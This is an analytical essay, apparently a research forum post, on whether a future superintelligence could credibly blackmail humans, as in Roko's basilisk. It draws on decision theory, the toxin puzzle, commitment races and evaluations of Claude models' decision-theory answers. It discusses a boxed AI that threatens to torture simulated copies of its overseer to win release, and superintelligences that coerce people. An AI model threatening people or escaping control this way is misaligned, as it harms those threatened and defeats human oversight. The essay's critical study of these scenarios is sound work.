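Nobody knows what causes the trend. Commenters have suggested that Anthropic trains its models on more text from LessWrong, or that companies increasingly train models to deal with other agents. If the first suggestion is right, the trend could end whenever Anthropic changes its training data. The answers also depend on the wording of the prompt. One commenter found that Fable, a later Anthropic model, takes both boxes by default but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

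Developers can also try to change the tendency by adjusting a model's internal activity. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses one-boxing, among other behaviours, to study these adjustments, called steering vectors. As the title suggests, they don't always work. Still, a superintelligence might take one box or two because its developers wanted it to, and tests on its predecessors would not reveal that.

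A more serious problem is that a preference for evidential decision theory would not make an AI carry out acausal threats. By the time a superintelligence investigates someone who refused to pay, it already knows that they refused. Punishing them would not be evidence that they had paid, so an ordinary evidential reasoner has no reason to do it. An updateless agent might punish them, because it chooses a policy as if it had not yet learned what the person did. Predicting blackmail would require knowing which kind of agent the AI was, and most of the test questions don't distinguish between the two.

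Emery Cooper, who has studied programs that simulate each other, made a similar point about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Cooper looked at 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with the evidential answer. In 13 of them, functional decision theory and the updateless version of evidential theory recommended the same answer as ordinary evidential theory. Ordinary evidential theory clearly differed from the other two on only two questions. Cooper had left out other questions that were partly about something else. One was whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that a program will train an agent to follow causal decision theory. Claude answered no all four times, which counted as a causal answer even though a supporter of any theory might agree.

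The sensitivity required may be tiny, so even poor evidence from today's models might seem to be enough. Suppose somebody decides to help only if today's models pass a certain test, and the models have a 51% chance of passing if the eventual superintelligence would follow through on its threat and a 50% chance if it would bluff. That looks like a sensitivity of one percentage point, which is ten times what is needed when the superintelligence would gain a thousand times as much from the help as it would lose by punishing.

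It is doubtful that the superintelligence would see it this way. The models of 2026 have already given their answers, and the AI can't change those answers by deciding to punish someone. A causal reasoner would ignore the correlation, and Neal argues that this is correct when a prediction rests only on statistical patterns. A logical reasoner would consider the correlation only if the older models had in effect used its own decision procedure to answer. Models that switch from two boxes to one when told to ignore philosophers do not seem to be doing that. The correlation might also run the other way, since nobody knows whether models that cooperate with their copies will have successors more or less inclined to make threats.

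### What would the AI want people to do?

Even if a person could tell that a future AI would carry out its threat, they would still have to know what it would demand, and different AIs might make opposite demands.

One LessWrong commenter imagines two possible AIs that hate each other. The first will torture anyone who did not help create it, and the second will torture anyone who helped create the first. Another commenter adds an AI that punishes people for wasting their time thinking about this, and one that rewards them for it with unlimited free ice cream. A person who can't say which of these AIs is most likely doesn't know how to avoid punishment, so no AI gains much by threatening them.

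Horosphere replies that the possibilities are not equally likely. Whatever a superintelligence wants, it can probably get more of it by existing, so an AI that wanted people to help create it is easier to believe in than one that hands out ice cream. (A third commenter objects that things that don't exist can't want anything. But the AI would exist by the time it decided whether to punish anyone, and could then wish that it had existed sooner.)

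This reply is right to dismiss the ice cream, but it does not settle what the AI would demand. Each AI would want *itself* to exist, and money that helps one may help its rival be built first. The demands also differ between Roko's version and Horosphere's. Roko's readers were supposed to give all their disposable income to reducing existential risks, while Horosphere, citing the basilisk, would not work on making AI safe even if able to. Someone who obeyed one of these demands might well be punished for ignoring the other.

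Uncertainty about the demand also makes a threat less valuable to the AI. Suppose a donation would help exactly one of a thousand possible AIs, and nobody can tell which. If that AI would gain a million times what it would lose by punishing, the expected gain for each of the thousand is only a thousand times that loss. The sensitivity required then rises from about one in a million to about one in a thousand. If the donation is as likely to harm an AI as to help it by the same amount, the expected gain is zero, and no sensitivity would be enough.

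Horosphere also replies that the AIs could coordinate. People developed timeless decision theory partly to explain how agents can cooperate without communicating, so it would be odd if superintelligences that used it could compete for human help but couldn't agree on how to share it. They might all punish anyone who failed to speed up AI in general. Horosphere has wondered, too, whether they would form a coalition to spare people who built a less "parochial" AI, meaning one less particular to Earth and more like what other intelligent species would build. But building such an AI might take longer, and an AI that wanted to exist soon might object to the delay.

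So even one person who accepts that the AIs would coordinate can think of two different agreements, one under which people should hurry and another under which they should take more time. The AIs might know which one they had settled on, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide what to do in 2026. The AIs might also agree not to blackmail anyone, as Critch's norms suggest.

Roko's post could itself help solve this problem. Schelling described the idea of a focal point, a choice that people make without communicating because it stands out and each expects the others to pick it. Horosphere suggests that the basilisk is now famous enough to serve as one. A future AI would know the story, would know that humans knew it, and might adopt its demand for that reason. This might settle roughly what the demand was. But in the version most people have heard, the demand is to help build the AI,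 without specifying which one. An AI that was bluffing could also make the same demand.

Rival AIs might also punish the blackmailer. Horosphere considers a friendly superintelligence, perhaps built by another species, that attacks any AI it finds torturing people. If the blackmailer lost a millionth of its resources this way on average, its threats would have to raise its chance of existing by about a millionth to be worthwhile. If one person's savings raise that chance by one in a trillion, the AI would need a million people who paid only because the threat was real. Horosphere thinks a millionth is probably far too high an estimate of the risk, and that blackmailers could band together if they outnumbered the friendly AIs. Both are possible, but they are two more things humans know nothing about.

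Many people on LessWrong dismiss the subject as a case of Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky coined that name in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned the idea into a dialogue. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep his promise, a large enough offer makes the gamble look worthwhile on average. Pascal hands over his wallet when the offer reaches 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. In one of Yudkowsky's versions, the mugger wants five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill an enormous number of people.

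A common answer is that Pascal should keep his wallet because the mugger might instead use magic powers to torture anyone foolish enough to pay. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than what the mugger says, so the two possibilities cancel out. Horosphere objects that the basilisk is different because it would be a machine built on this planet, perhaps within a few decades, by people already trying to build something like it, and it does not involve magic or another universe.

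Horosphere is right that the cancellation is less exact here. If a person thinks an AI that punishes refusal is even slightly more likely than one that punishes compliance, a terrible enough punishment could make complying seem worthwhile. But this only concerns whether a frightened person should comply. Pascal pays the mugger because the stakes are so high, and he would pay even if the mugger were lying.

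Horosphere's reasoning has this feature. In the April 2026 post, Horosphere argues that a person who gave the basilisk a probability of 0.1% would still regret ignoring it, because nothing matters more to someone being tortured than making it stop. Anyone who accepts this has a critical risk (the chance of punishment above which Ellsberg's victim gives in) of almost zero. They would give in at 0.1% and at 50%, so evidence that moved their estimate from one to the other would not change what they did. The more a person fears the punishment, the less their decision depends on whether the AI would really carry it out. Horosphere doesn't require a proof and says a very powerful counterargument would be enough, but reported after several months of asking that nobody had really provided one.

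## Whether a person can commit to paying, or to refusing

Someone who found the proof that Horosphere's three steps fail to provide, and could tell which future AIs would follow through on their threats, would be a responsive payer only if they acted on this knowledge. People often fail to do what they have resolved to do, so weakness of will might protect even someone who knew this.

### Kavka's toxin puzzle

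In *The Toxin Puzzle*, the philosopher Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin that would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay them $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check for this intention. They don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and they are free to change their mind once they have it.

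The money may be harder to get than it looks. By the afternoon the person will either have it or not, and drinking the toxin will only make them ill. They know at midnight that they will have no reason to drink it, so it is hard to see how they could sincerely intend to. They could plan to form the intention and drop it in the morning, but a person with that plan does not intend to drink the toxin. Kavka's character grits their teeth and mutters "I will drink that toxin" over and over as midnight approaches.

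Kavka concludes that intentions are "only partly volitional". He regards an intention as a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting. In his view, those reasons limit what people can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe.

The puzzle arises even if the scanner is fallible. Wapner (2024) models such a scanner in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* and puts the accuracy of present lie detection at roughly 70% to 80%. If the scanner is right 75% of the time, someone who intends to drink gets the million 75% of the time, and someone who is pretending gets it 25% of the time. The intention is still worth $500,000 on average, but it is no easier to form, and Wapner admits that the action his model recommends is irrational.

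The puzzle also shows how a vow differs from a disposition. Muttering changes only what the person says, and the scanner detects what they are disposed to do. A superintelligence investigating someone long afterwards would also want to know their disposition. A diary full of solemn promises to obey would be weak evidence of whether the writer would have paid a real blackmailer and refused a bluffer.

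### Who has to drink the toxin?

Someone trying to expose themselves to blackmail might seem to be in the same trouble as Kavka's character, but mostly they are not. If a future AI would punish them for refusing, and the punishment is worse than losing their savings, they have an ordinary reason to pay. If it would not punish them, they have an ordinary reason to keep the money. They never have to intend anything that they will later have no reason to do. (Roko's demand for all of a person's disposable income would still try anybody's patience.)

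The AI would find it harder to commit to punishing people. It would benefit if they expected punishment, but once they have refused, it has no more reason to punish them than Kavka's character has to drink the toxin. A refuser has a similar difficulty if they ever meet a threat they know to be real, because refusing will then bring the punishment and paying will prevent it. A lack of evidence therefore limits a would-be responsive payer, while a would-be refuser may have plenty of evidence and still struggle to form the intention to refuse.

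Kavka's character tries to get around the difficulty. Their son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests arranging a penalty for not drinking the toxin, such as a contract to give everything they own to their least favourite political party, or a hitman hired to kill them. Their daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's terms forbid such penalties, as well as hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

A person worried about a future AI is free to put their savings in an irrevocable trust and instruct the trustees never to give any of it to AI projects, which would make them a refuser as far as that money goes. They could also instruct the trustees to give it all to AI projects at once, but the money would then be gone whether or not any AI was bluffing. To become a responsive payer, they would have to instruct the trustees to pay if and only if a future AI would punish a refusal. A lawyer could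 write that clause, but no trustee could carry it out, except perhaps an advanced AI that could find out what the future AI would do.

A person can understand a decision theory without acquiring the dispositions it recommends. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, recalls that when he first learned about updateless reasoning, he resolved to be updateless. He later thought that early commitments could be disastrous, and was glad that he "couldn't actually commit to anything then". MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, distinguishes a standard of success from a method for meeting it. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but players need rules of thumb to achieve it, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He adds that some people become worse at doing what utilitarianism requires once they learn that it is true. Similarly, someone could accept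 every argument for refusing blackmail and still pay when threatened.

### Mechanical blackmail

The best-known argument for refusing comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*. It uses a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. The program sends the victim a letter when it starts, and the blackmailer can't stop it herself after that. She predicts the victim perfectly and runs the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay.

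A causal reasoner who gets the letter pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An evidential reasoner does the same. The blackmailer foresees this, so she runs the program. Either reasoner would have paid beforehand for a way to commit to refusing.

A functional decision theorist refuses to pay without needing a binding commitment. They treat their response to the letter as the output of a procedure that the blackmailer has already modelled. If the output is "pay", they get the letter and lose $1,000, but if it is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees this and almost certainly never sends the letter. They therefore refuse even if they do receive it.

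Refusing can still be better when the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time:

| | Someone who would pay | Someone who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| How often the blackmailer runs the program | Always | 0.09% of the time |
| Loss when she runs it | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss | $1,000 | $900 |

Refusers do slightly better on average, although one of them occasionally loses $1,000,000. In those cases, the refuser knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that paying $1,000 would prevent the loss. Yudkowsky and Soares think the refuser should still not pay, because anyone who would pay at that point would have been blackmailed every time.

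If the demand is *D*, the harm is *L* and the blackmailer's error rate is *e*, refusing costs *e* × *L* on average and paying costs *D*. Refusing is better when *e* is below *D*/*L*, which here is 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as an error rate at which one should pay. Refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so this looks like a misprint for 0.11%.)

Refusing looks much safer in an earlier version of the case, from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). The victim is an AI that trades shares. A researcher deploys a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. If the loss is exactly $150 million, refusing is better unless the researcher wrongly expects payment more than two-thirds of the time.

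The basilisk is at the other extreme, since the threat is torture and the demand is only money. If the torture would be a million times as bad as paying, refusing is better on average only if an AI would mistakenly punish fewer than one refuser in a million. Nobody knows how often a superintelligence would make such mistakes, so the calculation doesn't show that refusing is safe. But the danger comes from the AI's errors about people, and refusers don't create that danger by understanding the AI.

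Mechanical blackmail also differs from the basilisk in that the victim knows the threat is real, because the program is already running. If the blackmailer could send an identical letter without starting the program, she wouldn't need to start it, just as the New York bank robber didn't need real acid. A future superintelligence can't start a program in 2026 for people to inspect, so it can't rule out a bluff this way, which bears directly on the infeasibility claim.

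### Paying to avoid bad news

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a case they call evidential blackmail, which resembles a threat but contains none. A share-trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. She sends the message only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would not pay. In the message she explains all this and asks for the $100 million.

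An evidential reasoner pays because, given the message, paying means there is no scandal and the AI loses $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But the AI's decision has no effect on whether the scandal is real. An AI that would pay gets the message exactly when there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. It loses an average of $100.2 million, including $0.6 million from scandals, while an AI that would refuse loses only the $0.6 million.

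| | Mechanical blackmail | Evidential blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the blackmailer bring about the harm? | Yes, by running the program | No, the scandal is real or not already |
| Causal reasoner | Pays | Refuses |
| Evidential reasoner | Pays | Pays |
| Functional reasoner | Refuses | Refuses |

The researcher has no punishment to carry out, so nothing the AI does could give her a reason to carry one out. Somebody frightened of the basilisk might make a similar mistake by taking their reluctance to pay as a sign that a vengeful AI is coming, and giving money away to feel that the future looked better. The payment would give them only good news, and it would not depend on whether any AI would follow through.

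### Objections to refusing

The philosopher Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that its advice on blackmail is insane. He imagines someone who can keep a ruinous secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again. Schwarz says that of course the victim should pay. He thinks it makes no difference that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, because this person already has been.

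He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Which side does better depends largely on how one measures success. Among people who have already received the letter, those who pay do far better, but over a lifetime those who refuse may do better because they get fewer letters. Somebody might also reward causal reasoners and penalise functional ones, and then it would be a mistake to build an agent that followed the functional theory.

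MacAskill attacks the theory with a harsher case. A person must choose between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn them to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected the person to take the right box, and she left a note explaining this. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. By the reasoning that leads Yudkowsky and Soares to refuse blackmail, the person should take the left box and burn to death to save $100. Defenders of the theory reply that people disposed to take the left box will almost never find a bomb in it. That is true, but it doesn't help someone who can already see the bomb.

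MacAskill also doubts whether the theory gives definite advice. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, and different algorithms if it has its usual meaning. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which reading is right. He would say the same about whether a person and a blackmailer's model of them run the same algorithm. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether refusing would have kept the blackmailer away.

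MacAskill's point about predictors that rely on statistical links to traits such as nationality matters more in practice. He argues that a functional reasoner would naturally treat such a prediction as a mere correlation and act as a causal reasoner would. If an AI chose its victims this way, a person's refusal would not have deterred it, and the functional theory would no longer give them a reason to refuse.

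These objections concern how a rational person should respond to a threat known to be real, so they do little to help someone who wants to become vulnerable to blackmail. If Schwarz is right that paying is the sensible response to a real threat, more people may be willing to become responsive payers than Yudkowsky would like, but they would still need to know which threats were real.

Schwarz also suggests a more ordinary way to become a refuser. A person with enough pride would rather ruin both the blackmailer and themselves than submit. They will want to refuse when the letter arrives, so they can intend to refuse without any exotic decision theory. Kavka allows a similar exception in the toxin puzzle for "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from promises to themselves. A threat of torture would severely test such pride. Carrying out the threat would also probably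 not ruin a superintelligence, so the refuser would not have the satisfaction of ruining the blackmailer.

### Refusers who sometimes give in

A refuser doesn't need to understand the threatener, because their answer is the same whether or not the threat is real. Alice would need Bob's source code to be a responsive payer, but not to refuse him. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky thought that a well-designed Alice would commit in advance to refusing blackmail while accepting trades. To follow this policy, she would have to tell the two apart, for instance by asking whether Bob proposes to make her worse off than if he had ignored her. She can answer this from the terms of the proposal, without knowing whether he would follow through.

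One objection is that nobody can be sure of refusing every time. A person might hold out for years and then give in during a bad week. If such lapses gave an AI a reason to carry out its threats, everyone would be slightly vulnerable to blackmail.

Suppose a refuser gives in 1% of the time, whether or not the AI would carry out its threat. This person is in effect a credulous payer who seldom pays, so the AI does better by bluffing, however much it gains when the person gives in. If the AI gains 1,000,000 units of value from compliance and loses 10 by punishing a refusal, it gains 10,000 on average by bluffing and 9,990.10 by following through.

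Lapses give the AI a reason to follow through only if they are more common when the threat is real, by enough to satisfy the sensitivity condition. This is quite possible in mechanical blackmail, where the victim can see that the program is running and may panic. But the blackmailer gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, so she needs the victim to pay more than 99.9% of the time, and even someone who meant to refuse but gave in 99 times out of 100 would be a bad target.

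A superintelligence might need far fewer resources than that to punish people, so even rare lapses could make punishment worthwhile if they depended on whether it would follow through. It is hard to see how lapses could depend on that, since a nightmare or a frightening post would be the same if the eventual AI were bluffing. In a discussion of how badly humans handle threats, one LessWrong commenter said that many people give in to empty threats, and cited heaven and hell.

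Someone who had resolved to refuse, but would give in to a sound proof that an AI would punish them, would be a responsive payer, although such a proof would have to exist before they gave in.

### Racing to commit first

The advice to refuse assumes that the threatener adapts to the target, but the threatener may commit first and expect the target to adapt. Kokotajlo calls the resulting contest a commitment race and illustrates it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who throws their steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver still has theirs. If both throw their wheels out at once, they crash.

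Kokotajlo describes agents that care only about the expected consequences of their choices, and not about how they came to have those choices. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and will give in to any credible threat. Each therefore has a reason to commit as early as possible, before it has thought properly about what to commit to. He imagines two AIs that both resolve to punish bullying but have slightly different ideas of a fair bargain. When they meet many years later, each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

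An AI might be able to make such a commitment by altering its code. People find it much harder. Kokotajlo observes that even Inigo Montoya, the fictional swordsman who spends his life seeking revenge, needed his father's murder to become so committed. Kokotajlo also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and asks readers to imagine what would have happened if she had been able to commit to it.

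Who wins a race to commit between a person and a future AI depends on the order in which they learn about each other's commitments, which can differ from the order of dates. A person comes first if they resolve to refuse before giving the AI any thought. If they first work out what the AI has committed to and then decide how to respond, they come second, even if they do this decades before anyone builds the AI.

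A responsive payer has to deliberately let the AI commit first and then comply. They also have to see the commitment, or they may give in to one the AI never made. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver in thick fog may swerve because they imagine the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel, and so lose to someone who could still have turned.

Kokotajlo writes that bluffing is impossible in acausal bargaining because the other agents observe one's thoughts. That seems right for two programs that can read each other, but a human can't observe the thoughts of a future superintelligence.

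Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent that seems to have committed. He explains his alternative with the ultimatum game, in which two players have $10 to divide. One demands a share, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair. If the other player demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so the other player gains nothing by demanding more than half. He could respond to a demand for $9 in the same way, by agreeing with a probability slightly below 5/9.

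Yudkowsky gets only about $3.33 on average from the player who demands $6. But this is better than always refusing, which would leave him with nothing whenever someone honestly disagreed with him about what was fair. He also doesn't have to find out whether the other player has really committed to the demand, because he agrees equally often either way. The other player therefore gains nothing by making the commitment real.

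The same rule can be extended to blackmail. A blackmailer who offers only to refrain from harming someone has no fair claim to anything, so any chance of being paid would leave the blackmailer better off than a fair division would. The rule is therefore to always refuse a pure threat.

Not everyone thinks this solves the problem. Wei Dai replied that he had been thinking about commitment races on and off since 2009 without much progress. He did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Another participant objected that Yudkowsky's rule deters only opponents who respond to it. Other opponents might have their own reasons to commit early to unfair demands, and might then carry out their threats even though they gained nothing by it. A person who refused such an AI would suffer for it, which is a real risk of refusing. But the AI would have committed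 without regard to this person, and nothing the person knew about the AI would have given it a reason to punish them.

A LessWrong post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed an even simpler defence, in which an agent commits itself before it simulates its opponent. Within days the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent might be tempted to make an exception and yield to an opponent that had made itself unable to change its demand, like a rock with an ultimatum written on it. Opponents would then have a reason to bind themselves in this way. A person who wanted to be blackmailed could adopt that exception today, but it would give an AI a reason to bind itself only if the person could tell whether the AI had really done so or was pretending.

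## Scenarios in which the missing knowledge might not protect anyone

Nobody can check whether a future AI has bound itself to punish people, because it does not exist yet and nobody knows its design. People who worry about the basilisk have therefore proposed other scenarios. The AI might already be running, a person no cleverer than its victims might control it, or its builders might design it to punish. The victims might also have their own advanced AI to advise them. Each scenario bears on at least one of the five premises behind the infeasibility claim.

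### Copies of the target

In February 2010, a few months before Roko's post, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong published a thought experiment on LessWrong, *The AI in a box boxes you*. An AI is confined to a computer and can only exchange text with a man named Dave, who refuses to let it out. The AI tells him that it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him, each in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago. If a copy decides not to release it, the AI will torture that copy for a thousand subjective years. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

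If Dave is a copy, his refusal causes his own torture a moment later, so he has a reason to worry even if he is a causal reasoner. The philosopher Adam Elga described a similar case, in which Dr Evil learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argued that Dr Evil should think he is just as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should therefore surrender.

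The AI still does better by bluffing. Only the real Dave can release it, and he reads the same text on his screen whether the computer contains several million copies of him or none, so his sensitivity is zero. Even if the AI makes the copies, it gains nothing by torturing the ones that refuse, since none of them can open the box. As one LessWrong commenter pointed out, it could use the computing power to plan its next attempt instead.

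An AI might also run several million copies of Dave to find out by trial and error what to say to him. A man who hears the threat might then be a copy, created to test how well it works. But once he has answered, the test is over and the AI has no further use for him. So Dave could correctly think that he is probably a copy and still be wrong to expect torture.

How confident Dave should be that he is a copy depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a one-in-a-million chance that the AI has made three million copies of him. On one view, he should give a possibility more weight the more people it contains with exactly his experiences. The one-in-a-million possibility then gets about three million times as much weight, so he should be about 75% confident that he is a copy. On another view, he should reason as if he were picked at random from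 whichever people have exactly his experiences, and a possibility gets no extra weight for containing more of them. His chance of being a copy then stays at about one in a million.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, discusses a simpler case that raises the same disagreement. An experimenter tosses a coin and wakes a sleeping woman once if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he wakes her twice, and she doesn't remember the first time. Some philosophers think she should put the chance of heads at 1/2 when she wakes, and others say 1/3. Neal thinks the arguments for 1/3 are conclusive. His rule is to take into account the fact that *somebody* has all the memories one has. This would leave Dave at one in a million, because somebody has Dave's memories whether or not there are copies. But for some of his puzzles Neal sets aside universes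 large enough to contain people with identical memories, and Armstrong's scenario depends on such people.

Whichever view Dave takes, his estimate depends on what the AI tells him. On the view that gives 75%, the AI can frighten him more by claiming to have made three billion copies, without making any. Vice's *The Superintelligent AI Says You're Just a Daydream* describes a version with a trillion minds, in which the AI also promises endless euphoria to those who open the box, and notes that it is hard to judge whether an AI is lying without knowing its motives. The promise gives the AI a further reason to bluff, because keeping it would use resources on every copy that complied.

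Armstrong added a variation that avoids the premise that the AI would rather bluff. In it, Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. An AI that can't lie can't bluff, so it would make this threat only if it intended to carry it out. Dave would need good evidence that it keeps its word, but not a detailed model of its mind. If he gave in only to AIs he had verified this way, he would be a responsive payer. Of the versions with copies, this comes closest to self-exposure. But somebody would still have to verify the honesty of a machine that is threatening to torture millions of people, and one commenter doubted that anyone could be certain of it. The verification also requires a machine to examine, which a person worried about a future superintelligence does not have.

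Another commenter asked why anyone would do the work of checking that an AI had bound itself, when they would be better off if it couldn't. Somebody answered that the AI might already have bound itself to punish people who refused to look. The questioner replied that this raised the same problem again, because Dave would need some reason to believe in that commitment before he had inspected anything, and nobody in the exchange gave one.

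Yudkowsky answered that he always presses the reset button in such situations, so an AI able to simulate him would know the threat was pointless. He admitted that he could not yet derive his policy of ignoring blackmail from his decision theory. One commenter recalled a whiteboard note that read "The Singularity Institute does NOT negotiate with counterfactual terrorists".

Copies also matter to Roko's original scenario, because they would allow an AI to punish people who had died. According to *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, some LessWrong users tried to work out how to erase evidence of themselves so that no future AI could reconstruct them. A faithful reconstruction would also let the AI learn how the person would have responded to a threat they knew to be real, which it could not learn from bank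 records. *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* argues that our era would be especially worth simulating for such purposes. It comes just before civilisation can lock in deals, so a simulation would reveal who ends up with power and whether they want to trade. These simulations would help an AI identify people who would give in to threats, but would not help people make themselves vulnerable in that way.

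### Blackmailers who are no cleverer than people

*Is acausal extortion possible* accepts that humans lack the computing power to model a superintelligence, and looks for a blackmailer that they could model. It describes an alien in another branch of the multiverse who controls an obedient superintelligence. The alien has the superintelligence simulate other branches, including ours, and notices somebody reading about this scenario. The alien decides to have the superintelligence make and torture a huge number of copies of the reader unless the reader takes a certain action.

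The scenario challenges the premise that the target needs detailed knowledge of the AI. If an ordinary mind makes the decision, predicting it might take no more insight than people already have into each other. But that insight often fails. The New York bank teller couldn't tell whether the woman standing in front of him had acid. The alien can also consult its superintelligence, and would presumably ask whether it had to carry out the torture. A competent adviser would advise against it. Somebody trying to predict the alien would therefore have to predict the advice too, or know that the alien was too stubborn to take it. The author later added that the alien is watching through a simulation, so a person would have to model what it sees as well as what it thinks.

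The author argues that the alien certainly exists because, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch. But by the same argument, aliens who bluff and aliens who want the opposite also exist. A person would need to know how common each kind is, and they can't learn that from the interpretation.

Nobody knows what the alien wants, either. The author thinks its demands would not be random, because agents with different goals often need similar things, such as resources. That is plausible, but two aliens that want resources may each want them for itself. In the author's ice cream example, one alien wants somebody to order chocolate instead of vanilla, because a chain of tiny effects will make some future AI suit it slightly better, while another alien wants them to order vanilla. The author concludes that anybody who understands acausal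 extortion will suffer whichever flavour they choose.

This gets the incentive wrong, because an alien gains nothing by punishing a customer who can't know which flavour it prefers. The threat won't make the customer order that flavour more often. In the comments, a critic asked how it could be blackmail if the victim didn't know what the blackmailer wanted. The critic eventually lost patience and offended the author by replying in capital letters as the alien, saying that it wanted the author to persuade a cryptocurrency billionaire to sponsor effective altruism (a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible).

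The scenario is more convincing if the blackmailer is a human on Earth. Suppose a rich and vindictive person threatens that, once they control a superintelligence, they will punish everyone who refused to invest in their AI company. Their targets can find out how this person has treated enemies before and see whether they put up money that they would lose by relenting. A target who would invest only if there was good evidence that the threat was sincere might well give the blackmailer a reason to mean it.

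If a person used a superintelligence to blackmail others, the target's knowledge of the superintelligence would hardly matter, because it would only be the weapon. The target would judge its owner by ordinary human motives, as Schelling's prisoner judges his kidnapper. The infeasibility claim is that people cannot give the superintelligence itself a reason to hurt them, so it can be true even if this sort of blackmail works. The owner would also have to keep control of the superintelligence long enough to use it, and the target would have to believe the owner could do so.

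### A machine built to punish

In a popular version of the basilisk, people build an AI that punishes everyone who did not help to build it, and each of them helps for fear that the others will succeed. The AI punishes people because its builders designed it to, not because of its own reasoning, so the premise that it would rather bluff does not apply. The builders would also know the AI's design, which nobody knows in the case of Roko's AI.

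Such a machine is a doomsday device, which retaliates automatically so that nobody has to choose to retaliate. A doomsday device deters only people who know about it, so the builders would want to advertise it. The threat would then be an ordinary one that somebody sends. The machine would punish people who refused even if they had never thought about it, so its follow-through would not depend on their reasoning about it. People could still expose themselves in a crude way by helping to build a machine that would punish them for giving up, much as Kavka's character considers hiring a hitman to make sure of drinking the toxin.

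One LessWrong commenter argues that people would first have to coordinate on building this particular machine, which is unlikely. Suppose the punishment would be 100 times as bad for a person as helping. Helping is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the machine will be finished without them and work as intended. If everyone expects the others to help, the chance may be that high, and their fear is justified. If everyone expects the others to ignore the project, the chance is close to zero and nobody has a reason to help. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, but everyone is better off if the project is ignored, and they can bring that about by doing nothing. To get the machine built, they would have to choose, from all the AIs they might build, one that extorts people, and then keep working on it even though each of them would prefer that it never existed.

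People do sometimes band together to punish those who don't contribute, as when armies have shot deserters. But an army has armed officers who can punish a deserter the same day. The builders of the machine couldn't carry out their threats until they had finished it, and their targets would have until then to stop them. A small, well-funded group might not need the public's help, and would then have little reason to threaten the public for refusing.

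The same commenter thinks that the AIs people are actually trying to build may be worse, because they might kill everyone, including their builders. Nobody would then gain by being a builder, so an agreement to stop should be easier to reach than if the AI spared them. The commenter admits that no such agreement has been reached, because most people don't find the danger obvious.

Horosphere objected that the argument about coordination does not address the real worry, which is that an AI built for some other purpose might want people to have created it sooner. The objection is right about the acausal version, but such an AI has no built-in instruction to punish, so all five premises apply to it again.

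A purpose-built machine also has to behave as its builders intended, perhaps for decades. Judging by today's language models, this would be hard. Kundu and colleagues found that small changes in a question could alter how models behaved, and the steering vectors developers use to adjust a model's behaviour don't always work. A punishing machine would have to identify the people who refused and spare those who helped. It would have to keep following this complicated rule as its circumstances changed, even after it became intelligent enough to question the rule.

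The machine would not have to be perfectly reliable, though. If it punished 60% of the people who refused and 20% of those who helped, helping would reduce a person's risk by 40 percentage points. If being punished were a loss of 100 and helping a loss of 1, helping would leave them 39 better off on average. But if the machine went wrong by punishing everybody or nobody, helping would not reduce their risk at all. The builders could therefore tolerate many errors if they knew that the machine would treat helpers better, but anyone who helped to build it without knowing this would be gambling.

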